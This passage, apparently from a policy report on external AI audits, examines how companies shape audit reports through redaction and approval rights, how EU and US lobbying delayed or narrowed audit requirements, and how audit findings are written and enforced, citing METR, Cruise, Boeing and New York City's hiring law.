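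| METR's study of four companies, early 2026 | Redaction and silent withdrawal, but no approval of the final report | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal teams | Anything that relied only on public information |
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
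| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, and requests to delay publication | In Apollo Research's case, the conditions and limits of its work |

METR had more freedom to state its conclusions at Anthropic in November than at OpenAI in June. But "any non-public information" covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company, so a company that has given up its veto can still leave readers with very little evidence for a conclusion. The terms for OpenAI's newer assessors look closer to Anthropic's, though none has yet tested them with a damaging report.

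### Self-censorship

A company can put pressure on an evaluator without making threats, because the evaluator knows the company can end the relationship. In its November assessment, METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in admitted to a similar worry.

METR gave the most detailed account of this pressure in its study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and it acknowledged that this affected both the study's design and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

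Any careful author would cut a claim that was both weak and irrelevant, but an auditor who demands better evidence for criticism than for praise can produce a misleading report. Suppose Norvale's auditor has ten favourable observations and ten unfavourable ones, all equally well supported. If the auditor includes all the praise but only the five criticisms that no one could dispute, the report will have twice as many favourable observations as unfavourable ones and make Norvale look better than it is, even though every sentence is true.

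METR also let each company leave the study silently at any time before approving the use of its non-public information. A fifth company could have joined and left without readers knowing. If regulators used the same rule for grid operators, the results could understate how common serious faults are. For example, ten operators might volunteer, three of them with serious faults. If each of those three had a 50% chance of withdrawing after seeing a draft, an average of 1.5 faulty operators would remain among 8.5. The published fault rate would be about 18%, when the true rate was 30%.

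METR had reasons to accept these terms. The exercise was a pilot, and four rival companies might not have opened their internal systems to an outsider on stricter terms. The companies had no right to approve the final report. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure rules next time. Because METR is open about the terms, readers can allow for a bias, but they have to guess how large it is.

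### Boeing, Cruise and HireVue

METR's reports are about companies that develop frontier models. The Boeing 737 MAX, Cruise's driverless cars and HireVue's hiring software were all in everyday use, and in each case the audited company influenced the official or public account in a different way.

The flight-control software in the 737 MAX was conventional automation, not AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf while Boeing still paid and managed them. In a 2016 internal survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In one simulator test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several of the authorised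 employees knew about the test, but none of them told the FAA.

The survey recorded what employees felt, and it doesn't prove that any of them signed a false finding. The evidence is much better for a separate FAA document that set out the training pilots would need. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about when the software could operate. Because of this, the FAA deleted all mention of the software from the final version, and airlines' manuals and training materials then left it out too. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud, but Boeing's admission stands. Congress has since made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large airliners to interfere with employees who act for the FAA.

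Cruise ran robotaxis that relied on AI. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, they relied on a video to explain the crash. They did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing it clearly in the video. Cruise's written report to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging.

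Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but it did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Prosecutors took a harsher view of Cruise's written report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Both conclusions may be right, since the firm's was about the meetings and the prosecutors' was about the report, but Cruise was also paying the firm.

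The federal road-safety regulator fined Cruise another $1.5 million, and a California commission fined it $112,500. These sums were tiny for a company that General Motors had spent billions on. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits hurt far more, because Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the country.

HireVue used AI to score applicants' answers in recorded job interviews. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and publicised the conclusion that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. But the auditors had looked at ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. In the same announcement, HireVue said it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and objected that it covered neither the facial analysis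 nor the predictions of job performance that critics had complained about.

No one has shown that HireVue changed the audit's wording. But a company can leave a narrow finding intact and still mislead people by quoting it without its limits. Norvale could do this by advertising that its adviser had "passed an independent audit" when the audit excluded storms. The auditor's contract should let the auditor correct such claims in public and require Norvale to show the auditor any press release that quotes the result.

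### How often pressure changes a conclusion

Companies' power over audit reports is well documented, as with Anthropic's redactions, OpenAI's right of approval and METR's own restraint. But there is very little evidence of a company making an AI auditor change a conclusion. METR denies that this happened with GPT-5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and its account of the four-company study describes omitted claims and a reluctance to contest redactions, but no reversed finding.

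The lack of known cases would be reassuring if people could usually compare drafts with final reports, but they almost never can. Suppose pressure changes the conclusion in 10% of audits, and the drafts become public in 2% of audits, whether or not the conclusion changed. Among 100 audits, ten would then have altered conclusions, and the chance that outsiders would know of none is:

*(1 − 0.10 × 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82*

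These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any low rate of disclosure. Many conclusions could be altered without outsiders knowing of any. The same lack of evidence means critics can't assume an evaluator gave in just because a company had the power to make it.

In the few cases where drafts are visible, they changed for different reasons. METR legitimately revised its review of the February risk report because it expected Anthropic to correct an error, and the main conclusion stayed the same. The FAA's training document changed because Boeing's staff had deceived the people who wrote it. The first change is known because METR published both versions, and the second because two crashes led to a criminal investigation.

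Researchers could learn more by asking auditors to seal a draft before the auditee sees it. A year or two later, a third party could open the drafts, count how many findings became milder and how many became harsher, and note the reason the auditor recorded for each change. If most changes were honest corrections, at least some should have made the findings harsher. If almost all of them made the findings milder, that would be a warning sign of pressure, but not proof, because auditees have more reason to point out errors that hurt them.

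### Protecting the final report

Norvale's contract should list the only grounds for a redaction. Personal data, details that would help an attacker, and genuine trade secrets would cover most legitimate requests. For each cut, Norvale would have to name the ground and the likely harm from publishing the material, and it could not remove a finding, its severity or the auditor's level of confidence. Redactions could also expire, because a substation's weakness is no longer sensitive once Norvale has fixed it, and an AI company's training method may be common knowledge within two years.

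The auditor should also keep a log of every change after the first draft, recording who asked for it, why, and what the auditor decided. METR's appendix on its two versions is a good start, but it leaves out changes made in earlier drafts. To make the log harder to falsify, the auditor can send the regulator a hash of each draft on the day it is finished, as with the control-room logs.

If the auditor thinks a redaction is unjustified, it should be able to say so in the report. Writing "Norvale removed the failure rate for storms, and we do not accept its reason" reveals nothing an attacker could use, but the hospital would know to ask questions. This right is of little use if Norvale can dismiss the auditor for exercising it, so the regulator should have to approve any early end to the contract.

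The regulator should also receive the full text. Its staff could then check whether the public version is a fair summary, as METR did when it compared Anthropic's private and public risk reports. Companies may not share the text voluntarily. Anthropic refused to give a House of Commons committee the material it had removed from METR's assessment, and had no legal duty to share it. A regulator would need the power to demand the text, and systems secure enough that companies couldn't reasonably object to handing it over.

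An auditor who can't publish an honest report may have to resign, and a silent resignation helps only the auditee. Financial regulators dealt with this problem long ago. When the auditor of an American listed company resigns, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The company must also publicly file a letter from the former auditor saying whether that disclosure is correct. Norvale's contract could copy this almost word for word, with the regulator publishing both statements.

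## How lobbying postpones and narrows audit requirements

Norvale and its auditor can write good safeguards into a contract, but another grid company may refuse to sign a similar one. Only a law can impose the same terms on both companies. Companies therefore have a reason to lobby legislators, long before an auditor arrives, to postpone an audit requirement or word it so that it doesn't apply to them. This lobbying is usually legal, and legislators often ask for it because they need the information.

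### Five ways to weaken a duty

Suppose a new law requires outside audits of AI systems that help run power grids. A later start date would let Norvale use its AI adviser for another year or two before anyone had to check it. A narrower definition might exempt programs that only give advice. Legislators could also let the vendor assess its own product, or keep the outside auditor but withhold the training data. Finally, they could leave the law unchanged but give the authority no money to enforce it.

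Small changes like these add up. The first draft of a rule might cover 100 grid systems, for example. If a narrower definition removes 40 of them and half of the remaining 60 qualify for self-assessment, 30 still need an external audit. If the authority has enough staff to check on only a fifth of those, it can enforce the requirement for six systems.

### How the EU postponed its rules

The AI Act of 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most rules on the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include safety components of power grids. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date was August 2, 2027. Companies expected to rely on harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

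On July 3, 2025, the heads of nearly 50 large European companies published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the EU AI Act. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists the signatories, who included Airbus, Siemens Energy, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral. Many of these companies would operate high-risk systems more than develop them. The signatories accepted the Act's principles but called its rules unclear and overlapping, and they wanted the pause to also cover general-purpose models.

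The Polish government also proposed delaying parts of the Act, as the EU had already done with some sustainability rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In their letter, the companies welcomed "recent discussions" about a delay. The Commission was not yet willing to grant a general pause, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”*, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said she would decide by the end of August if standards were not ready.

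The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on November 19, 2025, proposed that the high-risk rules start only once standards or other guidance were available, with a final date in case they never were. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. It did no impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical in nature".

Parliament and the member states dropped the link to standards and chose fixed dates. Their negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Parliament adopted it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline. The high-risk rules now apply to Annex III systems from December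 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in products from August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months.

The delay affects outside audits less than these dates suggest. For grid safety components, it mostly postpones a self-assessment. It matters more for products such as medical devices, which often need outside assessment by a notified body. Laws on cybersecurity, data protection and product safety still apply, so *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, goes too far in saying that risky systems could stay on the market "without any safeguards".

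A temporary delay can lead to a permanent exemption. Under Article 111 of the Act, systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under Recital 39 of the European Union's new regulation, one unit on the market is enough to qualify a design. If Norvale's vendor lawfully sells one copy of its adviser in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it. Vendors that frequently update their models will have more trouble keeping the exemption, unless they can argue that each update is minor.

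### Changes to scope, access and enforcement

The European Union regulation that extends the AI Act's deadlines also changes the Act's scope. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills (2026) writes that the extension changes only the schedule, which is true of the new dates alone. But other articles of the regulation move machinery to a part of the Act where most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2, 2028. Protection could end up about the same, but nobody can judge this until the Commission writes the rules.

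The regulation also narrows the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and recital 7 lets the provider determine that purpose. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as automation and performance optimisation. Norvale's vendor could describe its adviser as a tool for restoring power faster. But the next paragraph still covers any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety", and bad advice could get a repair crew electrocuted. The adviser should therefore still count, though the vendor judges this first and an authority would have to notice a mistake.

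The European Commission's proposal would have weakened outside assessment by removing the references that let notified bodies examine the training and test data of AI in regulated products. The final text restores those references. It also gives new powers to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, which can order companies it supervises to give access to their systems and can appoint independent outside auditors to help. A company that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers cover AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms.

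It is less clear who will pay for enforcement. The European Commission estimated in 2025 that the AI Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, and that it could fill 15 of those posts by moving existing employees. Recital 29 of the final regulation calls for "adequate" resources but gives no figure and defers to the normal budget process. A recital explains a law and doesn't create a duty by itself, so the AI Office could have too few staff to use its powers.

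### The lobbying record and the official reasons

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. They also count 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament in the current term, compared with one in the previous term. These figures show that the industry had money and access, but not how much effort went into delaying the AI Act, because they cover all digital policy, including privacy rules that the Commission proposed to change at the same time.

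CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked in writing that the Act not apply until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance or standards were available. DIGITALEUROPE, another trade group, made almost the same request for the high-risk rules. Meta asked for a pause to allow "meaningful reforms", which suggests it wanted time to change the rules as well as to prepare for them.

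The EU's official reason for postponing the rules was that standards were late and member states had not set up the authorities and assessment bodies they needed. Euronews (2025) reported much the same explanation when the Commission proposed the delay. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) also argued in February that standards would not be ready, but the group wanted a delay, so its agreement is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from BSI (2026), which earns money from assessments and warned against a long delay, but still acknowledged "real implementation challenges" in the member states.

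Missing standards therefore explain much of the pressure for a later date, but they didn't make a delay inevitable. The AI Act lets the Commission write *common specifications* to substitute for harmonised standards if the standards bodies are late. Drafting them would also have taken months, but the Commission could have started when the standards first fell behind.

German politics explains why machinery got a different regime from medical devices better than the official reason, which is overlap with the machinery law. Medical devices have overlapping laws too, and both sectors were waiting for late standards. In April 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German business leaders that he would try to free industrial AI from the EU's "regulatory straightjacket", according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. On April 23, Table.Media's *Industrial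 AI* (2026) reported that the member states still rejected weaker rules for industrial AI, but two weeks later they agreed to move machinery to the different regime.

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) links that change to an industry letter signed by more than 50 associations. Lobby groups have to show their members results, so they may overstate their influence. The timing and Merz's promise support the claim here, although members of Parliament had wanted such a change for months.

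A fair account of lobbying also has to include the requests that failed:

| Request | Who made it | Result in the final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A two-year pause, including for general-purpose models | The companies that signed the July 2025 letter | 16 months for Annex III systems, 12 for AI in products, and no pause for general-purpose models |
| A start date that depends on standards | CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE | Rejected in favour of fixed dates, after the Commission had proposed a version of it |
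| No registration of systems that providers themselves judge not to be high-risk | DIGITALEUROPE and Dot Europe, a group with large technology companies as members | Rejected, but companies have to register less information |
| Machinery moved out of the Act's main regime | German machinery makers and DIGITALEUROPE | Accepted |
| Less overlap for medical devices | DIGITALEUROPE | Devices stay in the main regime, but the Commission may limit duplicate requirements |
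| Notified bodies can still test datasets | BSI | Accepted |

The industry won a delay, its most important request, but not on the terms it wanted. The trade association CCIA called the delay the "bare minimum", while the consumer organisation BEUC said the deal rolled back key protections. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

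### Testing whether lobbying caused a change

If a law resembles a company's submission, the company may have influenced it. But the company may also have quoted an existing draft, or both may have responded to the same problem. A researcher can compare each draft with the submissions made before it, check whether the text changed after the lobbying, and then look for other causes. The value of a match in wording depends on how likely it would have been anyway:

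*odds after finding a match = odds before × (chance of a match if lobbying caused the clause ÷ chance of a match if it did not)*

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that lobbying caused a clause. If the clause is 90% likely to match the lobbyist's comments when lobbying caused it and 10% likely when it did not, finding a match raises the odds to nine to one. But if the lobbyist was commenting on a draft that already contained the clause, a match is about 90% likely either way, and the odds stay even.

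One sentence in Article 43(3) of the amended AI Act says that a manufacturer does not need outside assessment merely because a product's safety components include a high-risk AI system, though the law for that product may still require it. A position paper by VDMA, the German association of machinery makers, contains nearly the same sentence, with "obligated" where the law has "required".

The timing also seems to fit. According to Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2026), an entry in Germany's official lobbying register, VDMA sent the paper to the German labour and economy ministries on April 22, 2026. That was 15 days before the negotiators reached their deal. This evidence could be used to claim that the machinery makers wrote part of the law, but it is incomplete.

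But VDMA was commenting on a proposal from the Council presidency, the member state then chairing the negotiations. The paper introduces the passage with "We support this proposal" and suggests wording changes. The sentence may well have been in the presidency's draft already. The published copy of the paper doesn't clearly distinguish the draft from VDMA's edits, so the match is weak evidence.

VDMA's other requests help only a little in judging its influence on the law. In its paper, VDMA proposed wording that would have let manufacturers rely on "other recognised means" besides the harmonised standards and common specifications in the Act, and asked for an extra exception in the definition of a safety component. The final law includes neither. VDMA also wanted the Commission to use delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block, instead of the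 implementing acts in the presidency's draft. The final law does use delegated acts, but Parliament would want to keep a veto regardless of VDMA's position.

The clause may have a more ordinary explanation than lobbying. The 2024 Act already let some manufacturers avoid outside assessment if they followed harmonised standards, and recital 20 of the new regulation presents the change as clarifying that option. The evidence shows that VDMA supported the clause, but not that VDMA's support led to its inclusion. Comparing the presidency's earlier drafts with any VDMA submissions that came before them could help show whether it did.

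The same method gives a clearer answer about whether lobbying helped move machinery out of the main regime. VDMA said it firmly supported the move. The member states were still resisting in late April but gave way soon after Germany's chancellor took up the cause. Industry pressure probably contributed to that change, whereas the sentence in Article 43(3) might well have been included without it.

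### Audit clauses in American states

American legislators have repeatedly drafted requirements for outside audits of frontier developers, but few have survived. Colorado's law instead addressed discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and relied on companies' own assessments.

| Measure | Strongest audit or assessment clause | What happened to it | Position in December 2026 |
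|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | A yearly audit by an outsider, from 2026 | The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 | Not law |
| California SB 53 | A yearly audit by an outsider, from 2030 | Legislators removed it in September 2025 | In force, with a duty to disclose any use of outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act | A yearly audit by an outsider | Legislators removed it before passing the bill in June 2025 | Signed, and due to start on January 1, 2027 |
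| Colorado SB 24-205 | Impact assessments by the companies themselves | Legislators moved the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law | A narrower law without those assessments is due to start on January 1, 2027 |

Audit requirements can also get stronger as a bill progresses, as they did in SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's first version, introduced in February 2024, relied on developers to certify their own compliance under penalty of perjury. Amendments that summer added the outside audit. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and legislators weakened other parts of it in August, but the audit clause stayed. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected mainly that it covered the most expensive models regardless of how risky their use was. The companies may have influenced the veto, but there is little sign that the audit clause was the main reason.

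Wiener tried again with SB 53, whose audit clause would not have applied until 2030. Legislators removed even this shortly before the final vote, although a panel that Newsom had set up after the veto spoke favourably of third-party assessment in June 2025. Two likely causes are industry opposition and Wiener's need for the signature of Newsom, who had already vetoed one bill. These are hard to separate, since a governor's objections can reflect what companies have told him.

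New York legislators had removed the audit clause from the RAISE Act by June 2025, so Leading the Future, a political fund often suspected of causing the removal, can't have done so. The fund, backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began that August with more than $100 million and later campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the act in the state assembly. It could have affected the later amendments, which Governor Kathy Hochul made a condition of signing and which brought the act closer to SB 53. The amended law also creates an office to oversee developers and lets it charge them for its costs, which partly protects enforcement from budget cuts.

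Colorado's experience shows that even a short delay can keep a law from ever taking effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on a revision in 2025, so they postponed the law by five months. They replaced it before those five months ended, so no company ever had to comply with the original.

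### Federal attempts to override the states

A company that doesn't want to follow different rules in each state can ask Congress to replace them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress had failed, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage state legislators from adding audit requirements to a bill.

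Other members of Congress want more outside scrutiny. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to put advanced models through a government testing programme before release. A separate bill would direct NIST, the standards agency, to write voluntary guidelines for outside auditors. As of early December 2026, Congress had neither overridden the state laws nor required outside audits of frontier models. The White House accord provides for such audits, but they are voluntary.

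A single federal law could both require audits and end state rules, and a developer might accept the audits in exchange. The public would not necessarily gain, because a weak federal audit that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act could leave outsiders with less information than they have now.

### The case for waiting

Companies often know things that legislators don't. A machinery maker can point out that two laws require separate paperwork for the same emergency stop, which an official in Brussels may have no other way to learn. Legislators would write worse laws if they refused to hear from the industry, but they also need to hear from hospital staff, grid customers and independent engineers, who rarely have a lobbying budget.

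An audit that comes too early can also do harm. Without a standard, two notified bodies might judge the same medical device by different criteria, and its maker could choose the more lenient body. Auditors who are unsure what counts as safe tend to check only that the right documents exist. If there are also too few auditors, good products wait in a queue, as medical devices did after 2021.

Small firms have the strongest complaint about cost, because much of the compliance work is the same however many copies a firm sells. DIGITALEUROPE puts the first-year cost of duplicate compliance for a typical smaller manufacturer at up to €600,000. That would be 6% of revenue for a firm with sales of €10 million and 0.006% for one with sales of €10 billion. The figure is an upper limit from a study with industry backing, so the usual cost may be much lower. The difference in burden is also a better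 argument for helping small firms than for giving everyone more time. The EU's new regulation does help small firms, for example with simpler documents, but the delay applies equally to the largest companies.

### How delay can cause more delay

A deadline gives people a reason to finish the standards. Once it moves, a standards committee can put off a difficult argument and a ministry can wait until next year to hire inspectors. The Commission's original proposal would have made this worse, because late standards would have delayed the start of the law, up to the final date. It would also have given companies' employees who sit on the standards committees an incentive to work slowly, though there is no good evidence that they slowed the work on purpose.

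BSI warned that uncertainty about the start date would also discourage assessment bodies from investing in staff and methods, so they might still be unready when the rules took effect. The Good Lobby, a civil society group, similarly argues that a delay is "not a solution" while parts of the system are still being built.

The fixed dates in the final regulation are an improvement, but companies have now seen the EU move a deadline six days before it arrived. Suppose preparing for an audit costs a firm €300,000, all of which it would save by waiting if the EU postponed the rules again and then dropped them. If managers think there is a 40% chance of that, waiting saves an expected €120,000, so they may wait even if they expect the law to survive. If enough firms wait, they can truthfully tell legislators in 2027 that the industry isn't ready.

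Legislators can reduce this risk by postponing only the duties that depend on the missing standards. Norvale's vendor doesn't need a finished standard to keep tamper-evident logs, report serious incidents or preserve old model versions for an auditor. If those duties had started in August 2026, the first auditors would have had 16 months of evidence to examine. The EU could also have required the Commission to publish common specifications by a set date if the standards were still late. The new regulation states only that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are ready in time, and sets no penalty if they aren't.

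### Lobbying by firms that sell audits

Some companies lobby for more auditing because they would be paid to do it. BSI runs a notified body, and in its paper on the Commission's proposal it asked for fixed dates, the right to test datasets, and no change to the list of products under the main regime. The final regulation includes fixed dates and the right to test datasets, and it changes the product list only for machinery. BSI also wanted outside assessment to be a "core part" of overseeing general-purpose AI, which could bring firms like BSI a lot of new work.

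BSI's argument about datasets has merit despite its interest, because a notified body that can't look at the training data may miss that a scanner's AI was trained on few images of older women. BSI's requests about its own supervision need more scepticism. It wanted authorities to approve existing notified bodies for AI work by extending their current status, without a full new examination, and it objected to a fixed deadline for applying.

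The regulation lets medical-device bodies assess AI in the products they already cover if authorities have checked their independence and the competence of their staff, and it requires them to apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. There is a reasonable case for not checking a firm's independence twice, but BSI itself acknowledged that authorities had assessed these bodies for their knowledge of medical devices, not of AI. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, warns that its members may need an entirely new designation. If many fail to get one in time, manufacturers will have a good argument for another delay.

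## Publishing the report and acting on it

A hospital that depends on Norvale's electricity is safer after an audit only if its managers can understand the report and someone with authority acts on it.

### What a usable report states

The report should first state what the auditor examined and against which criteria. For Norvale, that means the version of the AI adviser, the substations and weather conditions, and the four claims with their thresholds. The report should also list what the auditor asked to see and which of those requests Norvale or its vendor refused. It should state how many days the team spent on each part and describe how it did the tests, because "we reviewed the logs" could mean 300 logs drawn at random or ten that a manager picked.

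For each finding, the report should give a verdict, the supporting evidence, and the auditor's confidence in the verdict. The auditor should disclose who paid for the audit, any ties to the auditee, and anything removed from the report before publication. The report should also list changes that would invalidate its findings, such as a new model version or fewer staff on the night shift.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a legal minimum for audits of large online platforms. As quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), it requires the report to state the period covered, the third parties consulted and an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe.

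Brundage and colleagues want reports on frontier developers to follow a standard structure, which would make them easier to compare. They would give the full text to the company's board and executives and sometimes to regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else. Norvale's hospital might need something in between, such as a confidential note on the lines that supply it.

### One finding, written twice

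Suppose the auditor simulates 600 sensor faults to test Norvale's second claim. A useful finding might read:

> The adviser does not meet Norvale's claim that it withdraws its advice within 5 seconds of a sensor fault in at least 99% of cases. Version 4.1 withdrew its advice in time in 497 of 500 simulated faults in ordinary weather (99.4%), but in only 82 of 100 during storms. We are confident that it misses the threshold in storms, but we don't know why, because the vendor refused access to the model's internal data. Norvale should not use the adviser in storms until it passes a new test. This finding lapses if the vendor changes the model or Norvale replaces the sensors.

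An evasive auditor could describe the same results this way:

> The adviser responded promptly to almost 97% of sensor faults across a wide range of operating conditions. It could respond better in certain adverse scenarios, and management is committed to continuous improvement.

The evasive version contains no false statement, but it leaves out the 99% threshold, so a failing 97% looks like a good mark. It also averages the storm faults with five times as many ordinary ones. If the auditor had simulated another 4,500 faults in ordinary weather with the same success rate, the average would have risen above 99% and the adviser would have passed, with no improvement in storms. A hospital manager who read the first version would test the backup generator before the next storm. The evasive version gives the manager no reason to do so and sets no deadline for Norvale.

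### From finding to repair

Norvale should respond with a correction plan that names a person and a date for each step. It might stop using the adviser in storms on the day it receives the finding, get a fix from the vendor by May 31, and have the auditor test the fix by June 30. The new test should use 300 storm faults that the vendor hasn't seen. If the adviser handles them all in time, that is enough to support the 99% claim for storms. The auditor should also repeat some of the ordinary-weather tests, in case the fix broke something else. If the adviser fails again, it should stay off in storms. If staff can't reliably tell when a storm has begun, Norvale should shut the adviser down completely.

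Other grid companies may use the same adviser, but Norvale may not know which ones, so the vendor or the regulator has to warn them. An auditor can recommend all these steps but usually can't order any of them:

| Step | Who can order it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | Norvale's board, or a regulator with power over its licence | A regulator may have no power over the vendor |
| Re-test | Norvale, the regulator, or a customer whose contract provides for it | Someone has to pay, and the vendor has to cooperate |
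| Restricted use or shutdown | Norvale at once, or a regulator or court with the legal power | Staff must still be able to run the network by hand |
| Notice to other operators | The regulator, or Norvale through its contract with the vendor | Only the vendor may have the full list of customers |

Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, an operator that has reason to think a system is dangerous will have to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. National authorities will be able to order its repair, withdrawal or recall. The provider will have at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In the United States, regional bodies can require a grid company to correct a breach of the reliability standards, but a dangerous AI system might not breach any of them.

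The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the act provides no power to order a shutdown.

The report should also be updated as problems are fixed. The audit report on Google Play published by Google (2025) uses separate marks for duties where the company had already fixed a problem and duties where the problem remained. Without that distinction, a reader might avoid a system that is now safe or trust one that is still unsafe.

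### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws on AI audits with several years of results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for differences in outcomes by sex and race, and must post a summary of the audit online.

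For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's judgement. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use is covered, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the company has broken the law.

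Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed a racial disparity could help applicants bring a far more expensive discrimination case.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting what employers and vendors had posted by November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio:

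*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.9. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The true share could be higher, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example also rejected 40 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 40 were women, the selection rate for women would fall from 45% to 32% (45 of 140), and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues did this worst-case calculation for each group and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others,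 28% would be below 0.8.

Some audits used invented data, including one whose applicant scores came from a random number generator. Other audit reports were posted at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier record. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may also leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the omission, much as Norvale might leave out data from storms.

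The city agency rarely noticed such problems. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The agency had relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

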